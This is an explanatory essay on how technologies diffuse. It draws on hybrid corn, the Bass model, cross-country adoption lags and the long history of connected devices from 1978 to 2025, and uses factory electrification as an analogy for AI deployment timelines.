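# Why connected devices spread decades after they first worked, and what that implies for when AI is deployed

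## How the spread of a technology is measured

A connected device is a physical object, other than a phone or a computer, that sends or receives data over a network. The industry calls these objects the Internet of Things. Engineers had connected devices working by 1982, but the devices reached mass use only in the 2010s, in far smaller numbers than the industry had forecast. Such delays are common. Steamships, electricity and the personal computer all worked for years or decades before most of their eventual users adopted them. Economists and sociologists call the spread of a technology through a population of people or firms "diffusion" and have studied it closely since the 1940s.

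AI systems can do a growing share of the work that firms still give to people, and forecasts of how soon firms will hand that work over often rely on analogies with earlier technologies. Such an analogy is useful only if it correctly explains what took the time. If connected devices "took thirty years" to spread, that could mean that nobody sold one worth having for most of those years, or that buyers adopted them throughout, a few more each year. These two patterns would have different causes and different implications for AI.

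### Feasibility, product, adoption and depth of use

A technology is technically feasible once someone has shown a working example, regardless of what it cost or who could use it. A product, which usually comes later, is a version that people can buy and that does a job they need done. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to start using it. Depth of use is how much of the work the technology does after adoption.

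Even a plainly useful technology can take a long time to go from feasible to a product. Tractors can now handle nearly every field operation and crop, but the early models could handle far fewer of both, as Daniel Gross (2016) showed in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*. Farmers whose crops the early models could not handle had no suitable tractor to adopt, so they were not slow adopters.

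Counts of adopters also don't show how, or how much, each one uses a technology. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers (2003) recalled interviewing an Iowa farmer in 1954 about a new weed spray. The farmer described at length the unusual ways he used it, and Rogers ticked the box marked "adopter". A survey that counts the firms using a technology has the same weakness, because it counts a firm that tried it once the same as a firm that depends on it.

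The start lag is the time between a technology becoming technically feasible and its use starting to grow rapidly. The spread time is the time from then until most eventual users have adopted it. Rapid growth can be taken to start when 10 percent of eventual users have adopted the technology and to end when 90 percent have.

Two technologies can take the same total time but divide it very differently between start lag and spread time. One with a start lag of 25 years and a spread time of five looks like a failure for a generation, then arrives almost at once. If the start lag is five years and the spread time is 25, people can see the technology coming and have two decades to adjust. An observer who knows only that both took 30 years cannot tell them apart, and will probably misjudge a new technology that is still in its tenth year.

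### Rogers on who adopts, and how fast

Rogers treated diffusion as a kind of communication. Mass media tell people that an innovation exists, but most people decide whether to adopt it by asking others like themselves who already have it, and few rely on scientific studies. He argued that the speed of adoption depends on how potential adopters see the innovation, and he listed five attributes that matter. Relative advantage is how much better it seems than what it would replace, in money, convenience or prestige. Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, past experience and needs. Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use, and it is the only one of the five that slows adoption as it increases. Trialability is whether people can test it on a small scale first. Observability is whether other people can see the results.

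Everett Rogers gave the most weight to relative advantage and compatibility. His opening case illustrates a lack of compatibility. A health worker spent two years urging the 200 families of Los Molinas, a village in Peru, to boil their drinking water, but persuaded only eleven, because by local custom only the sick drank boiled water. His example of observability is solar water heaters in California, which tended to appear in clusters of three or four on one block, where neighbours could see them.

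The number of people who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few people adopt it at first, then many, then fewer and fewer as there are fewer people left to adopt it. Rogers placed the take-off, where the curve turns sharply upward, at about 10 to 20 percent adoption, when enough people have the technology for word of it to spread through personal networks. A related idea is critical mass, the level of adoption above which a technology keeps growing without outside help because each user makes it more valuable to the others.

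Rogers's five adopter groups come from the same data, plotted as new adopters per year instead of a running total. This turns the S into something close to a bell curve. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003), a critical history of how American farm advisers used the theory, describes how Rogers divided this curve in 1958. He found the mean date of adoption and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the dates scatter around the mean, and cut the curve at whole standard deviations.

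| Group | When its members adopt | Share of all adopters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innovators | more than two standard deviations before the mean date | 2.5% |
| Early adopters | between two and one standard deviations before it | 13.5% |
| Early majority | from one standard deviation before it up to the mean | 34% |
| Late majority | from the mean to one standard deviation after it | 34% |
| Laggards | more than one standard deviation after it | 16% |

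These percentages are properties of the bell curve, lightly rounded from 2.3, 13.6, 34.1, 34.1 and 15.9. They are the same for seed corn and video recorders, whether the standard deviation is two years or twenty, so they don't measure how fast a technology spreads. They also leave out people who never adopt, so a company that has sold to 16 percent of households has finished with the early adopters only if every household eventually buys. And nobody can assign people to the groups until the curve is nearly complete, because the mean adoption date depends on people who have not yet adopted.

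### Hybrid corn

Much of this theory began with hybrid corn. Its seed comes from a controlled cross between specially bred parent lines, and it yields more than ordinary open-pollinated corn. The plant breeder Donald Jones worked out the practical method, the double cross, in 1917 and 1918, and seed companies began selling hybrids in the 1920s.

In the early 1940s Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, studied how hybrid seed corn had spread, with money from the state's agricultural experiment station. His assistant Neal Gross was assigned to interview 300 farmers in two central Iowa communities, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. The farmers described from memory how they had come to use the seed. Ryan and Gross published the results in 1943. The dates when farmers adopted the seed formed a bell curve. Most farmers first heard of hybrids from salesmen,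 but their neighbours persuaded them to adopt them. Everett Rogers noted that every farmer who adopted the seed first tried it on part of his land, and that the typical farmer spent many years on trials before planting all his land with hybrids.

Hybrid corn seed was a great success, but individual farmers were slow to adopt it. In the later bulletin *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross dated the end of the experimental stage to about 1927 and near-universal use in Iowa to a little over ten years later. Some farmers adopted the seed a decade before others. *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, a guide for rural advisers, reports that Iowa farmers took an average of seven years to adopt hybrid seed after first hearing of it. Most of the delay therefore came after farmers knew about the seed, so ignorance explains little of it.

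The interviews relied on recall, which Rogers conceded is an unreliable way to date a decision. A more important limit here is that the study covered two communities in the best corn country in the United States, where companies were eager to sell. It could show how farmers responded to seed that was on offer, but not why farmers elsewhere were offered none.

That was the economist Zvi Griliches's subject. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve, the standard formula for an S, to the share of corn acreage under hybrids in each state and in smaller districts:

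share at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off, b is the slope, which sets how fast it climbs, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Griliches described each district's history by its origin (when adoption started), slope and ceiling, and looked for a separate explanation of each. His data are shares of land, so they reflect both how many farmers adopted and how much each one used the technology, unlike the count of farmers in the Iowa interviews.

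Griliches set the origin at the year when a district planted 10 percent of its corn to hybrids. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Southern farmers had little choice, because good hybrids for the South hardly existed before the mid-1940s. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), a shorter version for scientists, Griliches pointed out that Jones had invented a method of breeding, which breeders had to apply afresh in each locality because a hybrid bred for Iowa's growing season may do badly further south. The 10 percent date agreed closely with the year in which hybrids first clearly outyielded the old corn in local trials (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

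When hybrid corn first became available in a district depended mostly on the profits seed producers expected there. They went first where corn was densely grown, which meant a large market, and where breeding costs were low because a neighbouring district already had suitable lines. The rank correlation between a district's density of corn and its date of entry was 0.7. It rose to 0.9 without the Southeast, where public experiment stations had been late with their research and private seed companies had faced obstacles. Minnesota and Wisconsin got hybrids sooner than the size of their markets would suggest because their public stations had started research early.

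Once seed was available, the slope depended on the farmers' profits. Hybrids yielded some 15 to 20 percent more than the old varieties nearly everywhere, so the gain was worth far more on land that gave 50 bushels an acre than on land that gave 20, and more again on a farm with many acres of corn. A large gain is also easier to tell apart from the effects of good and bad years, so a farmer needs fewer seasons of trial to be sure of it. On Griliches's scale, a slope of 1 means that hybrids took four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of a district's corn, and a slope of 0.5 means that they took eight. Slopes were steepest around Iowa and shallowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta. Ceilings also depended on profit, and by 1959 they were close to 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt but only 30 to 60 percent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where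 the gain on much of the land did not cover the cost of the seed.

Counting from the double cross of 1918, the start lag for hybrid corn was about 18 years in the best parts of the Corn Belt and more than 30 in parts of the Deep South. The spread time in Iowa was at most about six years, since adoption there was complete by 1942. Most of the wait came before rapid growth began, even though hybrid corn is known for spreading quickly.

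Griliches thought the sociologists were answering a different question from his. He accepted that education and status may well determine which farmers in a county adopt first, but thought they varied too little between regions, or overlapped too much with land quality, to explain why whole regions differ. His own attempt to predict the slopes from living standards failed. Richard Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, has since disputed the claim that profit drove adoption. He argues that hybrids had no unambiguous economic advantage as late as 1936, and that early adopters were responding to a sustained campaign by the US Department of Agriculture. Its head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and kept a financial interest in it. Sutch attributes later adoption to the droughts that began in 1934. If he is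 right, promotion and drought caused some of the adoption that Griliches attributed to profit. Even so, the division of the curve into origin, slope and ceiling still holds, as does the finding that the South adopted later because it had to wait for seed.

That finding exposes a gap in Rogers's theory. His attributes describe how potential users see an innovation that is already available, so they mainly help explain the slope. Long start lags often arise earlier, before anyone has found it worthwhile to make a version that users could adopt. A standard criticism of the theory, which Rogers came to acknowledge, is that it blames individuals for not adopting an innovation when its suppliers may be at fault.

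### The Bass model

Marketing researchers wanted a formula that would forecast sales of a new product from a few early observations. The one that lasted came from Frank Bass in 1969:

f / (1 − F) = p + qF

F is the fraction of eventual buyers who have bought by a given time, and f is the rate at which that fraction is growing. Dividing f by 1 − F, the fraction still to buy, gives the chance per year, at that moment, that someone who has not yet bought will buy. The right-hand side splits that chance into two parts. The coefficient p covers influences that do not depend on other buyers, such as advertising or the buyer's own curiosity. The coefficient q measures imitation, and because it is multiplied by F, imitation has no effect at launch and a growing effect as the product spreads. Roughly, p corresponds to the influence of mass media in Rogers's account, and q to the influence of neighbours.

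Solving the equation shows that half the eventual buyers have bought after ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q) years. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which are typical of consumer products, about 3 percent of the market buys unprompted in the first year, and half the market has bought after about 6.5 years. If the product is ten times less attractive to people who don't know anyone who has one, so that p = 0.003, and q stays the same, reaching half the market takes about 12.7 years.

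| p | q | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years from 10% to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| 0.003 | 0.38 | 7.1 | 12.7 | 18.4 | 11.3 |

When a product has weak initial appeal, about three quarters of the added delay comes before the 10 percent mark. The time to reach 10 percent triples, while the time from 10 to 90 percent grows by less than two years. The product therefore goes through a long period of little growth, during which it is hard to tell from a failure, and then grows at close to the normal pace.

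The model starts when the product goes on sale, so it leaves out the years between a working example and a product. The size of the eventual market is also outside the model, and the forecaster has to supply or estimate it. Early sales are a poor guide to that size, because a small market that will soon be full and a large one that has barely begun can have nearly the same sales along the flat early part of the S-curve.

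### Average lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) is the broadest attempt to estimate how long countries take to adopt new technologies. It uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

In a 2008 draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn define the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention anywhere and its arrival in a given country. They fitted a model to the amount of each technology in use and inferred the arrival date from the bend of the curve, rather than looking up when the technology was first used there. Growth is fastest soon after arrival and then slows, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, the estimated arrival dates were 1813 in the United States, 25 years after the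 first American steamboat patent, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Of 1,278 combinations of country and technology, 394 gave implausible dates, more than ten years before the technology's invention. The results rest on the 836 estimates that were both plausible and precise.

The lags also vary widely around the average. In the draft, the mean was 47 years, the median 35 and the standard deviation 39. Differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries. The lags have shrunk over time. A technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years faster on average, and this trend began long before computers.

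Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, have since extended the exercise to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Their paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, gives an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 117 for mechanical spindles to 14 for personal computers, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. Newer technologies have shorter lags partly because they spread faster and partly because of the start date chosen for each technology. The 4G lag is counted from the commercial launch in Norway in 2009, when there was already a product. The 56-year lag for solar power is counted from a laboratory cell of 1954. The 37-year lag for electric cars is counted from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on the roads around 1900. The data also stop in 2023, so a technology launched in 2009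 cannot show a forty-year lag.

Arrival dates also don't show how intensively a technology is used. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the S-curve stops fitting once the data include intensity of use, such as electricity consumed rather than homes with a connection. Use can keep growing long after everyone has adopted a technology. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Mestieri therefore separate the gap between two countries' curves into a horizontal shift, which reflects later arrival, and a vertical shift, which reflects less intensive use. Fink and colleagues used the same method and found that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap in intensity was wider for newer ones, even though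 their arrival lags were shorter.

All these averages are biased because they include only technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues kept to major technologies that rich and poor countries alike have widely adopted, and nobody collects two centuries of national statistics on inventions that never spread. Suppose ten technologies become feasible in the same year, four of them take off after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and the other six never do. Measured after 45 years, the average start lag is 25 years. Measured after 25 years, it is 15, because only two have taken off. Someone choosing one of the ten at the outset should have expected neither figure, since the technology would most likely never spread.

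The dataset may also be biased the other way. Technologies that governments count for long enough to be included tend to need a great deal of construction, as railways, steel and power grids do. Cheaper or smaller inventions may have spread faster without leaving a record. The forty-five-year average therefore describes large technologies that eventually reached much of the world, and it is a poor starting estimate for one whose success is still in doubt.

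## Connected devices from 1982 to mass use

A start lag is the time between the first working example of a technology and the beginning of its rapid growth, and for connected devices both dates are disputed. Most timelines begin with a drinks machine at Carnegie Mellon University in 1982, but by then American households could already buy kits that switched lamps on and off through the wiring in their walls. Power companies and pipeline operators had also used telemetry, the reading of distant instruments by wire or radio, for decades, though mostly over lines that connected their own instruments to their own control rooms.

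### Home control over the power lines

The household kits used X10, a system from a small Scottish chip designer called Pico Electronics. Dave Rye, who joined Pico in 1974, wrote its history for the home automation website HomeToys. The engineers had the idea in 1975 and spent three years developing the chips. They tested the system in a rented house on Long Island, where it worked during the day but failed in the evening, when people came home and their appliances put electrical noise on the power lines. Pico had to redesign its chips to send each signal when the alternating current crosses zero, because the noise is lowest then.

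Rye dates the first sales, through the electronics chain Radio Shack, to 1978. Reed, in *Plug 'n Power*, prefers September 1979, the date Radio Shack gave. A plug-in module for a lamp or an appliance cost about $16 and the control unit $42.95, and the system needed no new wiring. From 1981 a $39.95 add-on let a TRS-80, Radio Shack's home computer, control up to 256 devices, but only while the computer was on and running the right program, so automating a whole house required a dedicated computer.

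The more ambitious GE Homeminder of 1984 showed a household's lamps and appliances on the television and took commands by telephone. It sold for just under $500. General Electric closed the division that marketed it, X10's makers bought back 50,000 units, and Radio Shack sold them off at $59.99 each.

X10 itself lasted, and IBM sold a version of it as Home Director, software that could learn a household's habits and run its lights to match, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Opening Your Home to Automation*. Around 1999 Rye put the installed base at more than 100 million units. That is a company executive's figure, it covers two decades, and one house might hold a dozen modules. Even a much lower figure would still mean that millions of people owned simple remote-controlled devices long before the industry had a name for them. Those were "connected devices" only if the wiring of a single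 house counts as a network.

### One-off devices on research networks

The Carnegie Mellon machine was on a computer network, but it was a one-off. David Nichols, a graduate student whose office was far from the machine, wanted to know before setting out whether it was empty or held only warm bottles. He emailed some friends about the problem, and John Zsarnay, a research engineer, built the hardware.

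The machine had six columns of bottles, each with a light that came on for a few seconds when someone bought a bottle and stayed on when the column was empty. In their emails, the builders describe monitoring these lights (Everhart, 1990, *Interesting uses of networking*), although many timelines say they fitted micro-switches to the bottle racks. Zsarnay's circuit sent the state of the lights down a serial cable to a small computer that already served the department's network. A program by another student, Mike Kazar, checked the lights about once a second, worked out when someone had refilled a column, and counted the minutes since. After three hours it listed the bottles as cold. Ivor Durham then added the machine to "finger", a standard program for looking up users on other computers, so that anyone on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, could check it.

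The hardware was cheap only because the department already had the computers and network connection it relied on. In the 1970s, an ARPANET connection cost about $100,000 to $150,000 a year for each host computer, and a minicomputer cost about $10,000 to $30,000, according to one message in the *History of IoT* discussion on a mailing list of internet veterans. The users worked nearby, and Kazar said in IBM's *The little-known story of the first IoT device* that checking the machine before going downstairs became standard procedure in the department.

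The service also depended on volunteers and an old machine, which went offline when the local distributor stopped selling bottles that fitted it. A similar interface for the department's sweet dispenser was ready in 1985, but there was no way to run a cable to the dispenser until later, and by then the controller box had gone missing. Somebody found the box about four years later under a pile of spare parts, and it still worked.

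The 1982 date comes from Kazar and is probably the date of a rebuild. Cole, a former computer operator who refilled the machine, recalled in *AOL in perspective* (2025) that a colleague wired it up in the 1970s to show when it was running low. Almes, in *History of IoT* (2023), placed the first program in the early 1970s and the ARPANET query in the late 1970s, and doubted that either counted as the Internet of Things. According to the department's history, a copy of which is kept by the University of Edinburgh, the programs were used for over a decade. The machine was offline by July 1990, so this also suggests a start before 1980.

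*Early IoT* (Brinkhoff, 2020) describes a similar hack at MIT, where Danny Hillis connected the lift buttons to the campus network so that people could call the lift from their keyboards.

The next famous case was a toaster, connected as a stunt for a trade show. In 1989 Dan Lynch, who organised the computer networking show Interop, challenged the engineer John Romkey to put a device online for the following year's show. Romkey chose a Sunbeam toaster that lowered the bread when its power came on and raised it when the power went off, so a computer only had to switch the current. In *Early IoT*, Auerbach (2020), who wrote some of the code, remembers a laptop with its case split open and wires running to a "scary looking relay", and a second toaster built by Simon Hackett. A person still had to put the bread in. According to Living Internet, a history website, a small robotic crane took over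 that job at the 1991 show.

People who were there disagree about the details. Romkey, interviewed in Avast's *The Internet's First Smart Device* (2019), said the team toasted the same two slices over and over because the venue's union objected to anyone else preparing food. Auerbach says they had forgotten to bring bread and had only one slice. He also thinks the show was in 1989, but the dates of Lynch's challenge point to 1990. Romkey had wanted to show what existing internet protocols could do, and he succeeded. He recalls that the audience was amused, and that few shared his worry that other people might be able to switch on a toaster.

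In late 1991 about fifteen researchers at the University of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory shared one coffee machine, and some of them had to climb several flights of stairs to reach it. Two of them pointed a camera at the pot and connected it to an idle test computer that could digitise video. The work took a day or so, according to Stafford-Fraser's *The Trojan Room Coffee Pot*, and gave everyone a small grey picture of the pot that refreshed about three times a minute. Colleagues put the picture on the web in November 1993. Visits passed one million around 1996 and two million in 1998, according to Stafford-Fraser's *The Story of the Trojan Room Coffee Pot*, and the laboratory switched the camera off in August 2001 when it moved. Those visitors were strangers looking at a single pot, so the numbers reflect the spread of the web and are weak evidence of demand for connected devices.

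### From ubiquitous computing to the "Internet of Things"

The idea that such devices might be everywhere came from PARC, Xerox's research centre in California. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Mark Weiser (1991) imagined hundreds of computers in each room, so ordinary that people would stop noticing them. They would come in three sizes, with tabs like sticky notes, pads like sheets of paper, and boards like blackboards. His group had built prototypes of all three and placed the boards in its conference rooms. Weiser expected processors and displays to be good enough by the end of the 1990s, but thought networks and software "more problematic". The wireless networks of the day had too few channels for hundreds of machines in every room, and a mobile device would have needed three separate kinds of connection.

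The phrase "Internet of Things" came eight years later and at first had a narrower meaning. Kevin Ashton, a brand manager at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, used it as the title of a presentation there in 1999. He explained in RFID Journal's *That 'Internet of Things' Thing* (2009) that people had created nearly all the data on the internet by typing, photographing or scanning, and that people are not very good at recording what happens to objects. He wanted computers to collect that information themselves, starting with radio tags on products.

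Ashton helped found the Auto-ID Center at MIT the same year, with money from Procter & Gamble, the razor maker Gillette and the body that runs the barcode system. Sarma, another founder, writes in *How Inexpensive RFID Is Revolutionizing the Supply Chain* (2012) that tags cost several dollars each and readers several thousand. The founders aimed for a ten-cent tag, so they stripped the chip down to little more than a number, which pointed to a record about the product on the internet. Large chipmakers turned them away, so start-ups made the first chips. In October 2003 the center handed its work over to a network of university laboratories and a standards organisation, according to the MIT Auto-ID Lab, one of those laboratories.

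Sanjay Sarma expected industry to make about 2.5 billion of the tags in 2012. Analysts generally leave them out of their device counts because they have no battery and transmit only when a reader is nearby. The phrase "Internet of Things" has thus moved beyond the tags it was coined for. McFarlane, who ran the center's European research, remarked in *The Origin of the Internet of Things* that people now seem to mean little more by it than sensors on a network.

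### Machine-to-machine links, thermostats and speakers

While researchers worked on tags, firms were putting mobile-phone radios into lorries, burglar alarms, payment terminals and electricity meters. The industry called these machine-to-machine links. Businesses and utilities paid a monthly fee to get one fact they wanted from a distant machine. The market was modest. ABI Research's *By 2026, Cellular IoT Devices Will Hit a Global Total* (2020) gives 180 million such devices worldwide at the end of 2014, more than two decades after the toaster.

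Connected devices for the home reached a mass market at about that time. By then many households had broadband, a wireless router and a smartphone to control the devices. Nest Labs began selling a $249 thermostat in 2011 that owners could adjust from their phones. Amazon's Echo, a speaker with the voice assistant Alexa, followed in late 2014, and by January 2019 customers had bought over 100 million Alexa devices, according to Hackaday's *Alexa, Remind Me of the First Time Your Product Category Failed* (2019). X10 took about 21 years to reach the same number. The article compares the Alexa figure with the roughly 120 million households in the United States, which makes the devices seem more common in American homes than they were, because Amazon sold them in many countries and some homes had several.

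### Fifty billion by 2020

The industry's most famous forecast came before most of this growth. In the interview *Ericsson CEO* (Mehta, 2010), Hans Vestberg, the new chief executive of the Swedish network equipment maker Ericsson, talked of 50 billion connected devices by 2020, including pacemakers, cash registers and electricity meters as well as phones. He repeated the number to shareholders two weeks later. The press release from that meeting, *CEO to shareholders* (Ericsson, 2010), calls it a vision and gives no calculation.

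Cisco, which also sells network equipment, did publish a method. Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, predicted 25 billion devices by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020, with phones and computers included. Dave Evans started from an estimate of 500 million devices in 2003 and a finding by Chinese researchers, from internet routing data, that the internet doubles in size every 5.32 years. The arithmetic does not lead to his numbers:

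devices in 2010 = 500 million × 2^(7/5.32) ≈ 1.2 billion

Evans gave 12.5 billion connected devices for 2010, ten times as many as his stated method produces, and credited the difference to the "explosive growth" of smartphones and tablets. He then doubled that figure twice to forecast 50 billion for 2020. Had he started from the 2003 figure and used the same doubling time, he would have forecast about 4.6 billion. He also dated the "birth" of the Internet of Things to 2008 or 2009, when devices supposedly came to outnumber people. His stated method would put that in about 2024.

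IBM's forecast was higher still, at a trillion devices by 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016). Forecasts began to fall within a few years. In 2015 Ericsson lowered its figure for 2020 to 26 billion, but presented this as confirmation that it was "well on the way" to 50 billion, Total Telecom reported. By 2016 Evans, who had left Cisco, expected 30 billion by 2020. Excluding phones, tablets and computers, the research firms Gartner and IDC expected 20.8 billion and 28.1 billion respectively. Gartner's estimate for 2016 was 6.4 billion.

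IEEE Spectrum attributed the exaggerated predictions partly to self-interest. Janna Anderson of Elon University, who helped survey more than 1,600 experts in 2013, found that people whose income depended on enthusiastic predictions were more likely to make them.

### What the counts include

At the end of 2020, 21.7 billion connected devices were in use, or 11.7 billion excluding phones and computers, according to IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020). The larger number is the fair one to compare with the forecast of 50 billion, since Evans and Ericsson both counted phones. It is 43 percent of the forecast. Comparisons that use the smaller number get 23 percent, which exaggerates the shortfall.

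Other firms counted fewer. ABI Research gave 6.6 billion for the end of 2020. IoT Now's *IoT devices have outstripped non-IoT connections* (2022) cites Transforma Insights' figure of 7.6 billion for the end of 2019, which suggests between 8.5 and 9 billion a year later. The three firms' totals for 2020 therefore differ by nearly a factor of two, even though all three left out phones and computers.

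One reason is that most connected devices don't use a phone company's network. About four fifths use short-range links such as Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and Zigbee, a low-power radio standard for sensors and switches. No company bills for these links, so there is no register of them. Analysts instead add up manufacturers' past sales and subtract a share for devices since thrown away. They must also guess how many of the devices were ever connected. Bill Morelli of the research firm IHS Markit told IEEE Spectrum that people switch on about 90 percent of communications devices but connect perhaps half of the internet-capable gadgets in cars.

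Estimates of cellular IoT connections at the end of 2020 differ widely, even though each connection has a SIM and an operator, which should make them easier to count. ABI Research gave 840 million. *Global cellular IoT connections grew half as fast in 2020 as 2019* (Hatton, 2021) added up 1.43 billion from 34 operators, and Zawya's *Global cellular IoT connections grew 12%* reported an estimate of 1.74 billion from the research firm Berg Insight. Berg Insight's figures for the three Chinese operators alone total more than 1.1 billion, which is above ABI's worldwide figure. The disagreement is therefore largely about China, and probably about how many of the SIMs its operators report are in working devices.

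Forecasts of connected devices also depend on whether they count electronic shelf labels, the small screens that show prices in supermarkets. Each label receives data over a radio link, so it meets the usual definition of a connected device, and one large shop can hold tens of thousands. A firm that includes them can add billions of devices to its forecast even if no household or factory uses connected devices more.

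The newest count, Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (April 2026), puts the total at 21 billion devices at the end of 2025, excluding phones and computers. Consumer products make up almost 60 percent of them, and China has 35 percent. Transforma expects 48 billion by 2035, with shelf labels and other inventory devices among the largest groups.

IoT Analytics has a nearly identical figure for the end of 2025, 21.1 billion. The agreement is partly luck, because unless one of the firms has restated its earlier numbers, Transforma's count must have grown by about 18 percent a year since 2019 and IoT Analytics' by under 13 percent a year since 2020. Estimates of cellular connections still differ widely, with Transforma at 2.4 billion and Berg Insight's latest count at 4.2 billion.

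IoT Analytics also forecast in 2018 that there would be 21.5 billion connected devices in 2025, which was almost exactly right. In 2020, after two years of strong growth, it raised the forecast to 30.9 billion, but the actual number was nearly a third lower.

Including about 10 billion phones and computers, the total at the end of 2025 was about 31 billion, roughly what Evans in 2016 expected for 2020. If the number of phones and computers stays the same and Transforma's forecast holds, the world will have 50 billion connected devices in about 2033, thirteen years later than predicted.

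### How long the start lag was

The start lag depends on which device was the first working example and on what counts as rapid growth. Nobody has counted the users of connected devices, so the 10 percent threshold can only apply to devices. If Transforma's forecast of 48 billion devices in 2035 is the provisional ceiling, the threshold is 4.8 billion. Gartner's estimates passed that number by 2016, and working backwards from Transforma's counts gives early 2017, so 2016 is a reasonable date for crossing the threshold.

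Two other dates for the take-off come from the industry. By 2009, devices outnumbered people, according to a shaky count by Cisco. In 2020, connected devices outnumbered phones and computers for the first time, according to IoT Analytics.

| First working example | Take-off in 2009 | Take-off in 2016 | Take-off in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X10 on sale, 1978 | 31 years | 38 years | 42 years |
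| Drinks machine on the ARPANET, 1982 | 27 years | 34 years | 38 years |
| Toaster on the internet, 1990 | 19 years | 26 years | 30 years |
| Nest thermostat on sale, 2011 | none | 5 years | 9 years |

The delay between the first connected device and take-off is anywhere from 5 to 42 years, depending much more on which device is counted as first than on which take-off date is used. Starting from the drinks machine as Cole and Almes remember it would add several more years. The estimate also depends on how many devices there will eventually be. Evans told IEEE Spectrum that he could imagine trillions of connected things in the long run. If he is right, 10 percent of the eventual total is at least 100 billion devices, and rapid growth has not yet begun.

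The 34 years from 1982 to 2016 come closest to the usual meaning of a start lag. But for nearly all of that time, nobody could have adopted the drinks machine, the toaster or the coffee pot, which a few engineers had built for themselves. Counting from the thermostat avoids that problem and gives a lag of about five years, which is short for any technology. But that count leaves out X10, which cost $16 a module and was sold in ordinary shops for the whole period.

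## The view that the surrounding infrastructure was missing

One explanation for the delay is that connected devices worked, but for about thirty years the things they depended on did not exist, or existed only in a few laboratories and offices. In 1982, computers and an ARPANET connection made it cheap to put a drinks machine at Carnegie Mellon online, but almost no other owner of a drinks machine had them. Economists call these complements, meaning other things that must be in place before a technology is useful. A complement can be a network or a standard, but also a skill or a way of organising work.

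On this view, connected devices spread late because the infrastructure they needed was missing, not because buyers were slow or the devices were bad. Use took off soon after the last important piece of that infrastructure arrived, and would have taken off earlier if that piece had arrived earlier.

### Electric motors in factories

The usual precedent is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David asked why computers had not yet raised productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He pointed out that Edison's first lamps and power stations were about as old in 1900 as the first microprocessors were in 1990. In 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according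 to Pethokoukis's *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023).

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electric motors in a factory to about 1883, the year after Edison began selling electric power. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts their share of factory power at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. The start lag was nearly 20 years, and the spread time was longer, since motors had not reached 90 percent by 1929.

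David's explanation begins with the layout of a steam-powered factory. One large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. All the shafts and belts turned whenever the engine ran, even if only one machine was in use. An engine breakdown could stop work in the whole building.

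Early motors replaced only the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Replacing the engine saved some fuel, but energy was only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, by Devine's estimate, and in large plants steam was often cheaper. Engineers then tried "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines, and eventually "unit drive", with a motor on every machine.

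With unit drive, machines no longer had to stand under a shaft, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work, and materials stopped travelling back and forth across the floor. Buildings could have one storey and lighter walls, because the ceiling no longer carried heavy shafting. A department could shut for repairs while the others kept running.

Most of these gains required a new building. A factory owner with a sound steam-driven plant would have had to scrap it to get them, and until the 1920s this was seldom profitable. Somebody also had to work out the details for each kind of plant, and it took years to train enough architects and engineers to do this.

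When the new factories came, productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after three decades of growth below 1 percent. Thirteen of the 14 major industry groups sped up. David and Wright credit other changes as well as motors. Electricity prices fell sharply after 1914–17 as large regional utilities took over from small local ones. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. Employers therefore had new reasons to save labour just as cheap power made it possible. These changes, together with the redesign of factories, explain the timing.

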